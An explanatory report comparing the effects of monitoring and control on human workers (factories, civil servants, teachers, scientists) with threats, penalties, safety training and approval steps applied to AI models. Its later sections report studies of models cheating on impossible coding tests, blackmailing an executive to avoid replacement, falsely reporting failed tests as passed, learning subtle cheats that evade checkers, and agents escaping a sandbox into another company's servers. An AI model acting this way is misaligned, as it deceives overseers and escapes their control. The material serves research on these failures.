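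An experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, comes closer to skilled work than giving points to a stranger does, because some of its tasks were much harder than others. Each of 693 workers earned a dollar for reading five details off each of 20 photographs of lacrosse matches. They could mark a photograph as unreadable and move on. Before a second batch, a randomly chosen group learned that anyone who marked more than eight photographs as unreadable would lose the dollar. The rule was deliberately weak. It could annoy workers but do little to discipline them, because anyone who wanted to cheat could still type in nonsense.

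The controlled workers got 5.5% fewer photographs right than they would have without the rule. The loss was 20.5% on the hardest third of the photographs and 8.3% on the middle third, with no clear loss on the easiest third. Workers who had spent the most time on the first batch, when nobody was checking, did 8.7% worse, while the others did no worse.

This is unusually direct evidence that the same control can lower performance more on harder work. But fear or distraction need not be the cause. Workers who have stopped caring save the most time by skimping on the hardest photographs, so we would expect their errors there too. The figures also count correct photographs rather than correct photographs per minute, so part of the loss may come from workers spending less time on the task, and the capability tax excludes that part.

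Resentment can also worsen behaviour that the employer is not checking. When researchers hired students to identify euro coins, checking the work and penalising mistakes improved accuracy only if the penalties were large, but it made the students less punctual whatever the size of the penalties. The researchers concluded that the students were retaliating for being distrusted. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, in which workers neglect unmeasured tasks to concentrate on measured ones, does not easily explain the lateness, because arriving on time hardly competes with identifying coins for a student's attention.

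### Curtains in a phone factory

At a mobile phone factory in southern China, managers could see across the whole floor. Coloured hats marked each person's role, and boards and computers displayed hourly output. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, placed three students there as ordinary assembly workers, and only three managers knew who they were. Their colleagues taught them faster methods, but told them to stop using these whenever a manager came near. One was to stick bar codes on a whole tray of chip covers before fitting any of them, which a student judged at least four times as fast as the official method.

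The factory paid a flat rate per shift, so the workers had no financial reason to work faster or to hide it when they did. They told the students that explaining a better method took too long, and that managers would want data the workers did not have. The suggestion boxes on every line stayed empty. By one student's account, the man who filled in the output board wrote 240 every hour without looking at the computer. He mostly wanted managers to stay away, whereas Soviet camp brigades, which also inflated their figures, did it to get food.

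Bernstein had planned to make the production lines more visible. Then engineers hung a curtain between two of them, and a worker remarked that they would get far more done if curtains went all the way round, so Bernstein tested her idea instead. Two of about 16 lines, chosen at random, worked behind curtains for five months, each with a day shift and a night shift. Their output of defect-free data cards rose from 216 to 240 an hour, while output on the other lines fell from 219 to 218. The curtained lines therefore gained about 25 cards an hour, or 11.5%, relative to the other lines. By this estimate, being visible had reduced the lines' output by about 10%.

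The size of the gain is uncertain. It is nearer 7% in calculations that allow for lasting differences between lines. Only two lines had curtains, so any other improvement on them that summer would look like an effect of the curtains. When Bernstein reduces each line to one average before the curtains and one after, the gain is 21 cards an hour, but the data are consistent with anything from about 2 to 40.

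Taking part in a study probably does not explain the rise in output, because the night shift thought the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, yet output rose more at night than by day. Behind the curtains, workers learned the jobs next to their own, moved over to clear bottlenecks and tried out ideas before having to justify them. They also no longer had to make a show of following the official method for visitors.

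With the curtains up, engineers could still follow every line's output on their computers, and they still came when a line stopped. The curtains only blocked managers' view of how people worked, which managers had used to enforce a slower method. Assembling data cards takes much less skill than research, but finding a better way to assemble them is a small piece of research, and workers hid this part of their work.

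### Officials who decide for themselves

Government offices pose a harder problem, because an unsupervised official may steal. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, studied the Nigerian civil service, where corruption is a serious concern. They compared independent engineers' assessments of progress on 4,700 public projects with survey data on how the responsible organisations managed their staff. A rise of one standard deviation in the autonomy an organisation gave its officials, enough to move an average organisation past about a third of the others, went with a project completion rate about 18% higher. The same rise in the use of incentives and monitoring went with a completion rate about 14% lower.

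These practices were not randomly assigned. A ministry whose projects kept stalling might have added monitoring, and one with able staff might have trusted them more. Either would link monitoring to worse performance even if monitoring did no harm.

Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) avoided this problem with an experiment on 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. The officers bought ordinary supplies for government offices, such as paper and printer toner, and an accounts office had to approve the purchases. Some officers got more authority, including more petty cash and a fixed list of the documents that the accounts office could demand. Others were offered bonuses for good value, a third group got both, and the rest got neither.

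Officers with more authority paid 9% less for goods of the same quality. This suggests that the approval process had not been preventing large-scale theft, because loosening it would then have raised prices. The savings were greatest where the accounts office tended to delay purchases until the end of the financial year. Bonuses did little on average and worked only where approvals came promptly, since an officer could not earn a bonus for a good deal while its approval was delayed.

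The loss here came from restriction, mostly one supervisor's delays, and not from fear or the officers' feelings about being distrusted. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, concludes that checking purchases before they happen probably does more harm than good in many countries. It suggests giving officials more freedom and auditing their purchases rigorously afterwards. Such audits are possible because paper and toner are standard goods, so an auditor can compare what two offices paid for them.

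### Monitoring that raised performance

In several trials, skilled staff did their jobs better when they were monitored. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) studied roughly 110 single-teacher village schools in India. In half of them, a pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day with a camera that recorded the time, and the teacher's pay depended on how many days of attendance the photographs showed. Teacher absence fell from 42% to 21%, and pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil past about 7% of the others.

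The camera recorded teachers' attendance but not the quality of their lessons. That was enough, because the main problem was that often no lesson took place. Teachers who came more often taught about as much on each day they were there, so measuring attendance did not lead them to neglect the rest of the job. The trial cannot separate the camera's effect from that of the pay, and a camera whose records had no consequences might have achieved little.

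Jackson and Schneider (2015) report that revenue at a car repair business rose 20% when mechanics had to follow detailed checklists and managers monitored whether they did. A mechanic who inspects every part on a list will find more faults. But revenue is an imperfect measure of skilled repair, since it also rises if mechanics sell customers work they don't need.

Airline captains are a better test, because their work calls for a lot of judgement. Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2020) told 335 captains at Virgin Atlantic that the airline would measure how often they saved fuel, for example by taxiing with an engine off. Over eight months the captains saved more fuel, especially those who also received personal targets, and their job satisfaction did not fall. All the captains knew they were being measured, so the study could estimate the effect of monitoring alone only by comparing their behaviour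 with the months before. The airline measured only a few precisely defined results, and the captains could still carry extra fuel or leave the engines running when they judged it necessary.

Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2024), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, describe two cases in which workers responded differently to monitoring. When an American call-centre company said it would check more calls, its staff made fewer suspected false reports, but some employees had already been behaving well without checks and did not change. Random monitoring of truck drivers in Liberia increased effort overall, although some drivers did less. An employer who checks everyone gains from workers who behave better when monitored but may lose from those who respond by doing less.

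Across workplaces generally, automated monitoring is associated with more stress but not with consistently better performance. This average is not very informative, because it combines cameras that get teachers to show up for class with software that counts a programmer's keystrokes, and because few of the studies follow people for long.

### Why early failure matters

Supervision can harm research even when the scientist is honest, hard-working and indifferent to being watched. The economist Gustavo Manso models research as a choice between a method people already understand and a new one that may be useless. Researchers try the new method partly to learn whether it works, and most of the benefit of that learning comes later.

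Suppose a scientist has two years. The known method succeeds in 60% of years. There is a 45% chance that the new method succeeds every year and a 55% chance that it never does. If she tries the new method first, she can expect 0.45 successes in the first year. In the second, she continues if it worked and returns to the known method if it didn't, which gives 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.78 expected successes. Her expected total is 1.23, compared with 1.20 if she uses the known method both years.

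The table shows how many points she can expect if each success that counts is worth one point to her, with the better choice in bold.

| Funder's rule | Known method both years | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Every success counts, and her job is safe | 1.20 | **1.23** |
| Every success counts, but a failed first year ends her funding | **0.96** | 0.90 |
| Every success counts, but she learns no results until the end | **1.20** | 1.05 |
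| Only second-year success counts, and her job is safe | 0.60 | **0.78** |

If a scientist will lose her funding after one bad year, a known method is a better choice for her than an untested one, even though she wants to succeed and would work equally hard on either. She would have no second year in which to use what she learned from a failed experiment. Soviet prisoners who hoped to earn their release had a similar reason to prefer modestly improving an engine to designing a new one.

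A reward for late success makes failure safe and also gives her a reason to work from the start. If she did nothing in the first year and used the known method in the second, she would expect 0.60 instead of 0.78. A fixed salary would also let her explore safely, but would not give her that reason to work. Manso adds that the funder has to commit in advance. After a failed first year, it may well prefer to give the money to someone else, and if she expects that, she will stick to the known method.

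In the third row, the scientist never finds out whether the first year's work succeeded, so she cannot learn from it and exploring is not worth the risk. Close attention to a scientist's results can therefore help originality, as long as she is told the results and nobody uses an early failure against her.

Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these predictions with a computer game in which people ran a lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Players chose a location, a price and a recipe. They had notes from a previous manager, who recommended a reasonable strategy in the business district, but the most profitable location was elsewhere. Some players received a fixed wage, some received half their profits from every round, and some received half their profits from the last ten rounds only.

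By the final round, about 80% of players with the late reward were selling in the best location, compared with about 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those who earned a share of every round's profit. Paying for performance in every round was therefore worse than a fixed wage for finding a new strategy. The threat of dismissal halfway through made players with the late reward explore less, and a payment to those dismissed partly offset this. The order of the results fits the model, but the size of the differences can't be assumed to hold in laboratories, because a bad round of the lemonade game lasts a minute or so and a failed experiment may take years.

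Some evidence from business points the same way. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) cites research by Lerner and Wulf on the heads of corporate laboratories. Those with more deferred pay oversaw more heavily cited patents, while short-term incentives made no apparent difference. Tian and Wang found more innovation at start-ups whose investors were more tolerant of failure. Both findings are correlations, and a company may choose patient investors because it expects breakthroughs.

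### Grants for people and grants for projects

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to support three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammals, would almost certainly fail, and they strongly advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. It worked within four years, the NIH renewed his grant, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. Capecchi wrote that his funding would have ended without strong results in time. His case shows that expert reviewers can be badly wrong, but not how often, because we rarely hear from scientists who ignored such advice and failed.

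Azoulay and colleagues compare two ways of funding scientists who, like Capecchi, run their own laboratories. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a project planned in advance, and is hard to renew without results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, supports a person rather than a project. It appoints its investigators for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction at any time. Those who are not renewed get two more years of funding while they look for another source.

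Hughes investigators still face demanding reviews. They publish an average of 29 papers in the first five years but submit only their five best, and they defend their work before a panel of leading scientists. The first review is fairly lenient about achievements, while the second depends much more on performance. This resembles the last row of the table, and the investigators get plenty of feedback, whereas NIH grantees get little between applications.

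According to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), a science blog, the study followed 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995, up to 2006. Because these scientists were already stars, Azoulay and colleagues compared them with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used each prizewinner's record to estimate the chance that Hughes would have chosen that person, and gave more weight to those with a higher chance. Under the usual weighting, a prizewinner with a 60% chance counts six times as much as one with a 20% chance. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date.

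| Papers after appointment | Hughes investigators, relative to prizewinners |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | +96% |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's own worst earlier paper | +35% |

Compared with the prizewinners, Hughes investigators also moved further from their earlier topics, used newer keywords, and were cited in a wider range of journals.

An obvious objection is that Hughes simply picks better scientists. Its selectors read letters, hear talks and know gossip that no publication record contains, and weighting can correct only for what the record shows. Azoulay and colleagues reply that if Hughes had merely spotted people who were about to do their best work, those people should rarely have published a paper that drew less notice than any of their earlier ones. They did so more often than the prizewinners, which Azoulay and colleagues take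 as a sign of riskier projects.

That reply is good but not decisive. Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the prizewinners and had 35% more flops, so each of their papers was about as likely to flop as a prizewinner's and about 40% more likely to be a major hit. Taking more risks would explain this if the risks were good ones, but so would having more talent and more ambition. The change in subject matter is harder to attribute to talent alone.

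Money and prestige also confound the comparison. Hughes investigators may have had more resources, attracted better students, and received more citations because of the Hughes name. Azoulay and colleagues list these possibilities and test them as far as their data allow. Taken at face value, the figures imply that NIH rules reduce a scientist's total papers by 28% and her most influential papers by 49%. These figures do not measure capability taxes, because the definition requires equal resources. They do suggest that the loss is greater for the most original work than for total output, so a funder who counted only papers would miss much of the loss. A lottery among the finalists for Hughes appointments would give a much better estimate.

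### When a check is worth having

Friebel and colleagues offer a simple way to decide when supervision pays, and tested it in a German bakery chain with 145 shops. Staff there had to fill in checklists on everything from when the bread left the oven to whether they had smiled at customers. Let *p* be the chance that something goes wrong, *k* what it costs, and *m* the share of problems that a checklist prevents. Filling it in costs *c* in time, and *θ* is the indirect cost, such as lost goodwill. Removing the checklist then gains the firm

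*c* + *θ* − *mpk*

Suppose a checklist costs a firm €7 a day, €4 in staff time and €3 in lost goodwill, and prevents half of all problems, each of which would cost €200. The checklist is worth keeping if a problem would otherwise occur on one day in ten, because it then saves an average of €10 a day, but not if a problem would occur on only one day in fifty, because it then saves €2.

The chain asked its staff which checklists wasted the most time, then removed two of them from a randomly chosen half of its shops. Sales there rose by 2.7%, and fewer shop managers left. Waste and theft did not measurably increase, and undercover shoppers gave the same scores. The time saved does not seem to explain the gain, because sales rose about as much in quiet hours as in busy ones. Staff did report more trust in the firm and more commitment to it.

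Before the trial, regional managers had predicted shop by shop where removing the lists would help. Sales rose by 5% in the shops they picked, which were about half of all the shops, and did not rise in the others. Without the lists, untrained workers became more likely to leave, perhaps because they had relied on them to know what to do. The overall estimate is fairly imprecise, but the managers' success at predicting where sales would rise suggests that the effect of control varies a great deal within one firm, and that people close to the work know where it is doing harm. Staff found one of the lists demeaning, and after the trial the chain abolished it in every shop. The chain brought back the other because it helped one shift tell the next what it had done.

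The formula explains much of the evidence from other workplaces. Indian teachers were absent so often that *p* was very large, and a photograph detected nearly every absence. In the Pakistani accounts office, *c* was large because approvals took so long. On the hardest lacrosse photographs, *θ* was large and *m* was close to zero, since the rule could not catch a careless answer. Supervision of skilled staff tends to help when shirking or theft is common and the standard is clear enough for an outsider to apply. It tends to hurt when most people would do the work properly unsupervised and the check catches few of those who wouldn't.

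The formula leaves out the harm done when a check stops good work, which matters little in a bakery but a great deal in research. Suppose 100 scientists each propose a project. Ninety projects would fail and waste one unit of money each, while ten would succeed and be worth 20 units each after costs. Reviewers who block 90% of the failures save 81 units. If they also block three of the ten successes, they lose 60, and the review is still worthwhile. If they block five, they lose 100, and the funder would do better to approve everything. Capecchi's reviewers were experts acting in good faith, and they would have blocked the project that won the Nobel Prize.

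Auditing finished work avoids that loss, because auditors can find faked data or misspent money without having to predict which ideas will succeed. But an audit comes too late to prevent harm done during the work, such as injury to patients in a drug trial. In those cases, a funder may have to approve work in advance and accept the loss.

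## Threats, rewards and penalties applied to AI models

A bakery worker who feels distrusted may do less for her employer tomorrow because she remembers how he treated her today. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and most AI agents, normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. People put pressure on models in two ways. A user can write a threat or a promise into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. This doesn't change the model, and the threat is gone when the conversation ends. A developer can instead penalise an answer during training. This changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so it affects every later conversation.

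### Threats, insults and flattery in prompts

Since at least 2023, users have promised chatbots tips or threatened them with death in the hope of better answers. Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found some support for hostility in *Mind Your Tone*, where they put 50 multiple-choice questions to ChatGPT-4o in five tones. It got 84.8% right when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, a difference of two questions. Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran a 50-question test again in a longer study with the same main title, and the gap shrank to 0.4 points.

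The longer study also used 570 questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. Some prompts threatened to destroy the model if it got the question wrong. A companion study, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), again used 570 MMLU questions, but with instructions to reason step by step. The table compares threatening prompts with neutral ones.

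| Model | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, step by step | Length of answer, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | −2.1 points | +0.9 points | −3% |
| ChatGPT-5-nano | −11.1 points | +0.5 points | +1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 points | −1.6 points | +18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 points | −1.2 points | +31% |

For three of the four models, the threat helped in one study and hurt in the other. ChatGPT-5-nano had the largest loss, about a fifth of its performance above the level of guessing, but the loss disappeared when the model reasoned step by step. Perhaps a threat mainly distracts a model that has to answer immediately. But the studies also worded their threats and neutral prompts differently, so step-by-step reasoning may not explain the change.

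Longer answers use more computing power. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 18% more under threat and was still slightly less accurate, so accuracy alone understates the loss in efficiency.

Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score by 10.4 points in the first study, more than the threat did. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) finds that positive emotional prompts made a model more sycophantic (more likely to tell users what they want to hear), while negative prompts had little effect on this. The study tested only one type of model, but if the result holds more widely, a researcher who praises an AI assistant may get more agreement with a bad hypothesis, which an exam score would not show.

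Other studies disagree about how much tone matters, partly because they tested different models. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports that highly toxic prompts cut accuracy by 4% in GPT-5-nano but by 36% in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) finds small and mostly insignificant effects in three larger models, with the clearest exceptions in philosophy and professional law. Dobariya and Kumar also found professional law among the most sensitive subjects, but they used only ten questions per subject, so a 20-point swing there was a difference of two questions.

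*No Universal Courtesy* (Kumar, 2026) used quality ratings of 22,500 answers in three languages and found that politeness improved the ratings by up to 11%, though not in every language or model. The ratings covered toxicity and readability as well as substance, so a rude answer to a rude prompt could score lower even if it was just as correct. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness helps on some questions and hurts on others, and that it is hard to predict which. Such effects can cancel out in an average over hundreds of questions.

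These effects are too inconsistent to resemble those on a worker who speeds up under the whip or freezes in fear. Threats should help fairly consistently if they make models try harder, or hurt fairly consistently if they cause something like panic. However, the tests mostly used inexpensive models and multiple-choice questions, and a single threatening sentence only weakly imitates the pressure on an AI agent that fails at the same task for hours.

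### Failure, desperation and cheating

Researchers can look for signs of such pressure inside a model. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and found a typical pattern for each emotion. They could then measure how strongly a pattern appeared while the model worked. They could also add the pattern artificially, which is called steering, to see what changed.

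Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes coding tasks with requirements that the model could not meet without cheating. The model's "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failed attempt, peaked as the model considered cheating, and faded once the cheat passed the tests. Steering the model towards desperation made cheating more common, and steering it towards calm made it less common. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the increase in cheating was from 5% to 70%.

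A second experiment did involve a threat. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant in a fictional company, learned that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs, and in 72% when the researchers steered it towards desperation. The released version rarely did so.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a more specific pattern, the difference between a task going badly and a task going well. They derived it from stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano, that never mentioned cheating. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B, a model with publicly available weights, a coding task whose tests contradicted each other. The instructions forbade editing the tests, so the honest response was to report the contradiction, but the model cheated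 in 97% of runs. Subtracting the "going badly" pattern reduced the cheating, up to a point.

| Amount subtracted | Runs with cheating | Replies that noticed the contradiction, in runs without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At 0.25, the model still recognised that the task was impossible, but it kept trying honest repairs for longer, and its scores on general tests stayed within two points of normal. At 0.5, it stopped cheating because it no longer recognised failure. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after reading that it had failed. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 5.8 points. A calm research assistant is useless if it cannot tell when an experiment has failed, so a developer would want the model to notice failure without being pushed towards cheating.

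The effect differs between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the pattern reduced cheating, but adding it did not increase cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, steering made no difference on a task with instructions that left it unclear whether copying was allowed. The doses that changed behavior were also about ten times larger than the rise that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues saw before the model cheated without steering.

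Jhaveri and colleagues produced a similar effect without steering. When they rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, it became 38 percentage points more likely to open an answer key. They also cite work by Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders in which repeated rejection made Gemma perform worse. These results are more worrying than those on rude prompts for anyone planning to use AI agents in research, because most research ideas fail and an honest supervisor has to reject a lot of work.

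This kind of damage may not lower exam scores. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a pattern in 25 models that responds to descriptions of pain, including humiliation and repeated failure. They steered a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 with this pattern and told the model to press one of two buttons, one of which did harm by deleting something harmless. The model chose that button 94% of the time, yet its accuracy on factual questions was 69%, against 68.5% without steering. A pattern for fear, added at the same strength, produced far fewer harmful choices. The model kept its knowledge but became much worse to work with, unlike Fenoaltea's frightened craftsman, who loses some of his skill.

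If a laboratory judges an AI agent by how many experiments succeed, cheating will make the agent look more productive. Suppose an agent runs 100 experiments and reports 70 successes, of which 30 are real and 40 are faked. It looks more than twice as good as an honest agent with 30 successes, but somebody has to find out which of its successes are real. Reading its explanations may not be enough, because Anthropic found that steering a model towards desperation sometimes increased cheating while the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical.

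None of these experiments shows that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in Claude's activations, only patterns tied to the passage the model was reading or writing. The model can still look back at earlier passages, so a run of failures in a long session can affect what it does next. A new session starts without those failures.

### How a training penalty works

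Training can affect a model beyond a single session. In reinforcement learning, the method behind most training rewards and penalties, a developer has the model try a task several times, and a program or another model scores each attempt. In one common version, the developer subtracts the average score from each attempt's score, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. The developer repeats this process over many tasks.

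The table shows four attempts at one task under two invented scoring schemes.

| Attempt | Score with rewards only | Score with penalties only | Difference from the average, both schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 2 | 0 | +0.75 |
| Honest success | 2 | 0 | +0.75 |
| Honest failure | 1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Cheating | 0 | −2 | −1.25 |

When training depends only on the differences between scores, a scheme that never gives a negative score changes a model's weights in exactly the same way as one that never gives a positive score, provided those differences are the same. A "penalty" in this kind of training is a lower score than the alternatives got. For a slave or a prisoner, losing a bonus was very different from being whipped, and Fenoaltea's whole theory depends on that difference.

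A training penalty also comes after the attempt is over. A separate program changes the weights, without the model reading its score or deciding to behave better. The next attempt comes from a slightly different model with no record of having cheated. A punished person, by contrast, remembers the punishment, expects it to happen again, and can decide whether to obey, resist or hide.

Rare behaviour is hard to remove this way. Suppose that a single number in the model determines *p*, its probability of cheating, through the standard S-shaped formula. On average, training moves that number in proportion to

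*p* × (1 − *p*) × (score for cheating − score for honesty)

If the model cheats half the time, the first two terms multiply to 0.25. If it cheats once in a thousand attempts, they multiply to about 0.001, so the push is 250 times weaker. A cheat that never occurs in training gets no push, although the model might still discover it later. A person, by contrast, can learn never to do something from being punished once or from seeing someone else punished.

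In some safety training, developers have models imitate written examples of good answers instead of scoring the models' answers. This involves no penalty, so any harm it causes cannot be an effect of punishment.

### What safety training does to reasoning

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of an "alignment tax", which considered whether models trained to be safe might be weaker than the raw models they came from. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Lin and colleagues later found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions.

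In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the most striking losses. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, to imitate examples of refusing harmful requests. They tested two sets of 1,000 examples separately, going through each set five times. In one set, every refusal followed the same few words of thought, while in the other, called SafeChain, each refusal followed lengthy reasoning.

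| Stage | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training in reasoning | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After training in reasoning | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals lowered the model's reasoning scores by 49%, compared with 11% for reasoned refusals. The short refusals left the model worse at reasoning than before it was trained to reason. One of the three tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, and the model went from solving 12 of them to 4.

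The model in this experiment was trained by imitation, so its drop in performance can be explained without anything like fear. It uses the same weights for refusals and mathematics, and 1,000 examples of thinking briefly and then stopping may have taught it to think briefly about everything. Training the same model on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would test this. If its performance fell as much, the safety content of the original training would not be the cause.

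The loss was much smaller when the examples resembled the model's own writing. A model derived from DeepSeek-R1 lost only one point on a test of graduate-level science after training on SafeChain, a set of examples generated by another DeepSeek-R1 model. The loss was small partly because the training had little effect, reducing the share of harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

The SafeChain paper reported that SafeChain could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues dispute this. *Mitigating Safety Tax* also cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and ability, so short reasoning alone may not be the problem.

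Several groups have since tried to reduce the performance lost to safety training. One method freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning. Another, model merging, combines the weights of different versions of a model. It worked best among the remedies that Lin and colleagues compared. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes choosing safety examples of moderate difficulty and scoring the answers with verifiable rewards. The survey on trustworthiness concludes that such methods reduce the loss but do not quite eliminate it.

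These results suggest that safety training doesn't inevitably cause a large loss in performance, since the loss varies so much with the examples and method used. But almost all the tests have known answers, so they don't show whether a model becomes worse at choosing a research question or noticing that a promising result is wrong.

### Learning a rule or learning not to get caught

Penalties could also make a model less honest without reducing its abilities. Developers reward models for succeeding at tasks and penalise cheating when they detect it. Some of these tasks turn out to be impossible, and on those a model scores best by cheating without being detected.

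Suppose honest work on an impossible task scores 0, an undetected cheat scores 1 and a detected one scores −1. The model has two ways to cheat. A checker catches the crude one 90% of the time, so crude cheats average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. It catches the subtle one only 20% of the time, so subtle cheats average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Training will therefore make crude cheats rarer and subtle ones more common. If the model goes from 50 crude and 10 subtle cheats in 100 attempts to 60 subtle ones, it still cheats 60 times, but the checker catches 12 cheats instead of 47, so the developer would probably conclude that the penalty had worked.

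A detected cheat would have to score below −4 to remove the incentive to use the subtle method. But a checker that sometimes flags honest work as cheating would then heavily penalise solutions that only look odd, and good research often looks odd at first. Giving the model 0.7 for reporting that the task is impossible would be better, because honesty would then score higher than either cheat. This works for coding tests deliberately made contradictory. But in open-ended research, nobody knows in advance which problems are impossible, so a developer who rewarded giving up might get a model that gives up too soon.

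Some evidence for this concern comes from a 2026 incident described by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, in which AI agents taking an effectively impossible cybersecurity test escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into another company's servers. Penalising visible distress could cause a similar problem. Anthropic warns that training models not to express emotion may leave the underlying patterns in place and teach the models to mask them.

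A model might also reason about a penalty before it happens, which would make training a little more like punishing a person who remembers past punishments. Suppose a model in training believes one answer is right but expects the scoring program to prefer another. It might reason that a low score for the honest answer would make it less honest, and give the expected answer, which it believes is false, to prevent that.

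A developer who saw only the answers and the scores could not tell this model from one that gives expected answers simply because training has rewarded them. Either habit would be bad for research. If the answer key is wrong and the model is right, each penalty makes the model a little more likely to repeat the accepted view, and a scientist who consults it will get the scorer's mistaken answer.

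The main reply to the argument about getting caught is that training can instil a value as well as a fear. Many children who are told off for stealing become adults who would not steal even if nobody could find out. Anthropic's work on blackmail and sabotage gives this reply some experimental support. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then tested them on fictional dilemmas in which the model could act unethically to achieve its goal.

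| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but with more explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 3% or less |

In the last set, the AI is never tempted to misbehave. Instead, a user asks for advice about, for example, getting around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the model gives a thoughtful answer based on Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. These examples give the model little practice in hiding its own misconduct, so learning not to get caught is a poor explanation for the improvement. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude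 rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

Training on close copies of the test was also less useful outside that test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Kutasov and colleagues point out that the method is risky because it hides the problem from the people looking for it.

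The experiment shows that training can change a model's behavior broadly, but it does not show that punishment can, because the models learned by imitating examples rather than from penalties. The models misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that they had partly learned how one character behaves. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their method would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. They also say it may become less effective as models grow more capable, though they have seen no sign of this yet.

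What a model learns from a reward also depends on how the developer describes the task. Jhaveri and colleagues discuss experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage other work. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but did not go on to sabotage other work. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the first models learned to see themselves as AIs that break rules, while the others learned only that cheating was allowed in that exercise. The scores were the same in both cases, so a developer who looked only at what the training rewarded and penalised could not have predicted which model would be safe to use in a laboratory.

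## Restrictions and human approval for AI agents that do research

Restricting what an AI agent may do doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't damage the model's abilities as safety training sometimes does. It can still make the agent's work worse by delaying it or ruling out things the agent would otherwise have tried. Developers may confine an agent to a sandbox (a closed computing environment with little or no internet access), require a person to approve certain steps, or have its work reviewed. AI companies have published figures on these controls, but mostly from programming, where results are easier to check than in open-ended research.

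### The cost of waiting

Suppose an AI agent needs 200 steps to test an idea for training language models. The steps include searching for earlier work, editing code and starting experiments. Each step takes three minutes, so the steps take ten hours in total. A person must approve some of them, and each approval takes 15 minutes to arrive.

| | No approvals | 1% of steps | 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
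| Steps that wait | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Total waiting time | 0 | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Time to finish | 10 hours | 10.5 hours | 15 hours |
| **Capability tax, if time is held equal** | 0 | 5% | 33% |
| **Capability tax, if computing power is held equal** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

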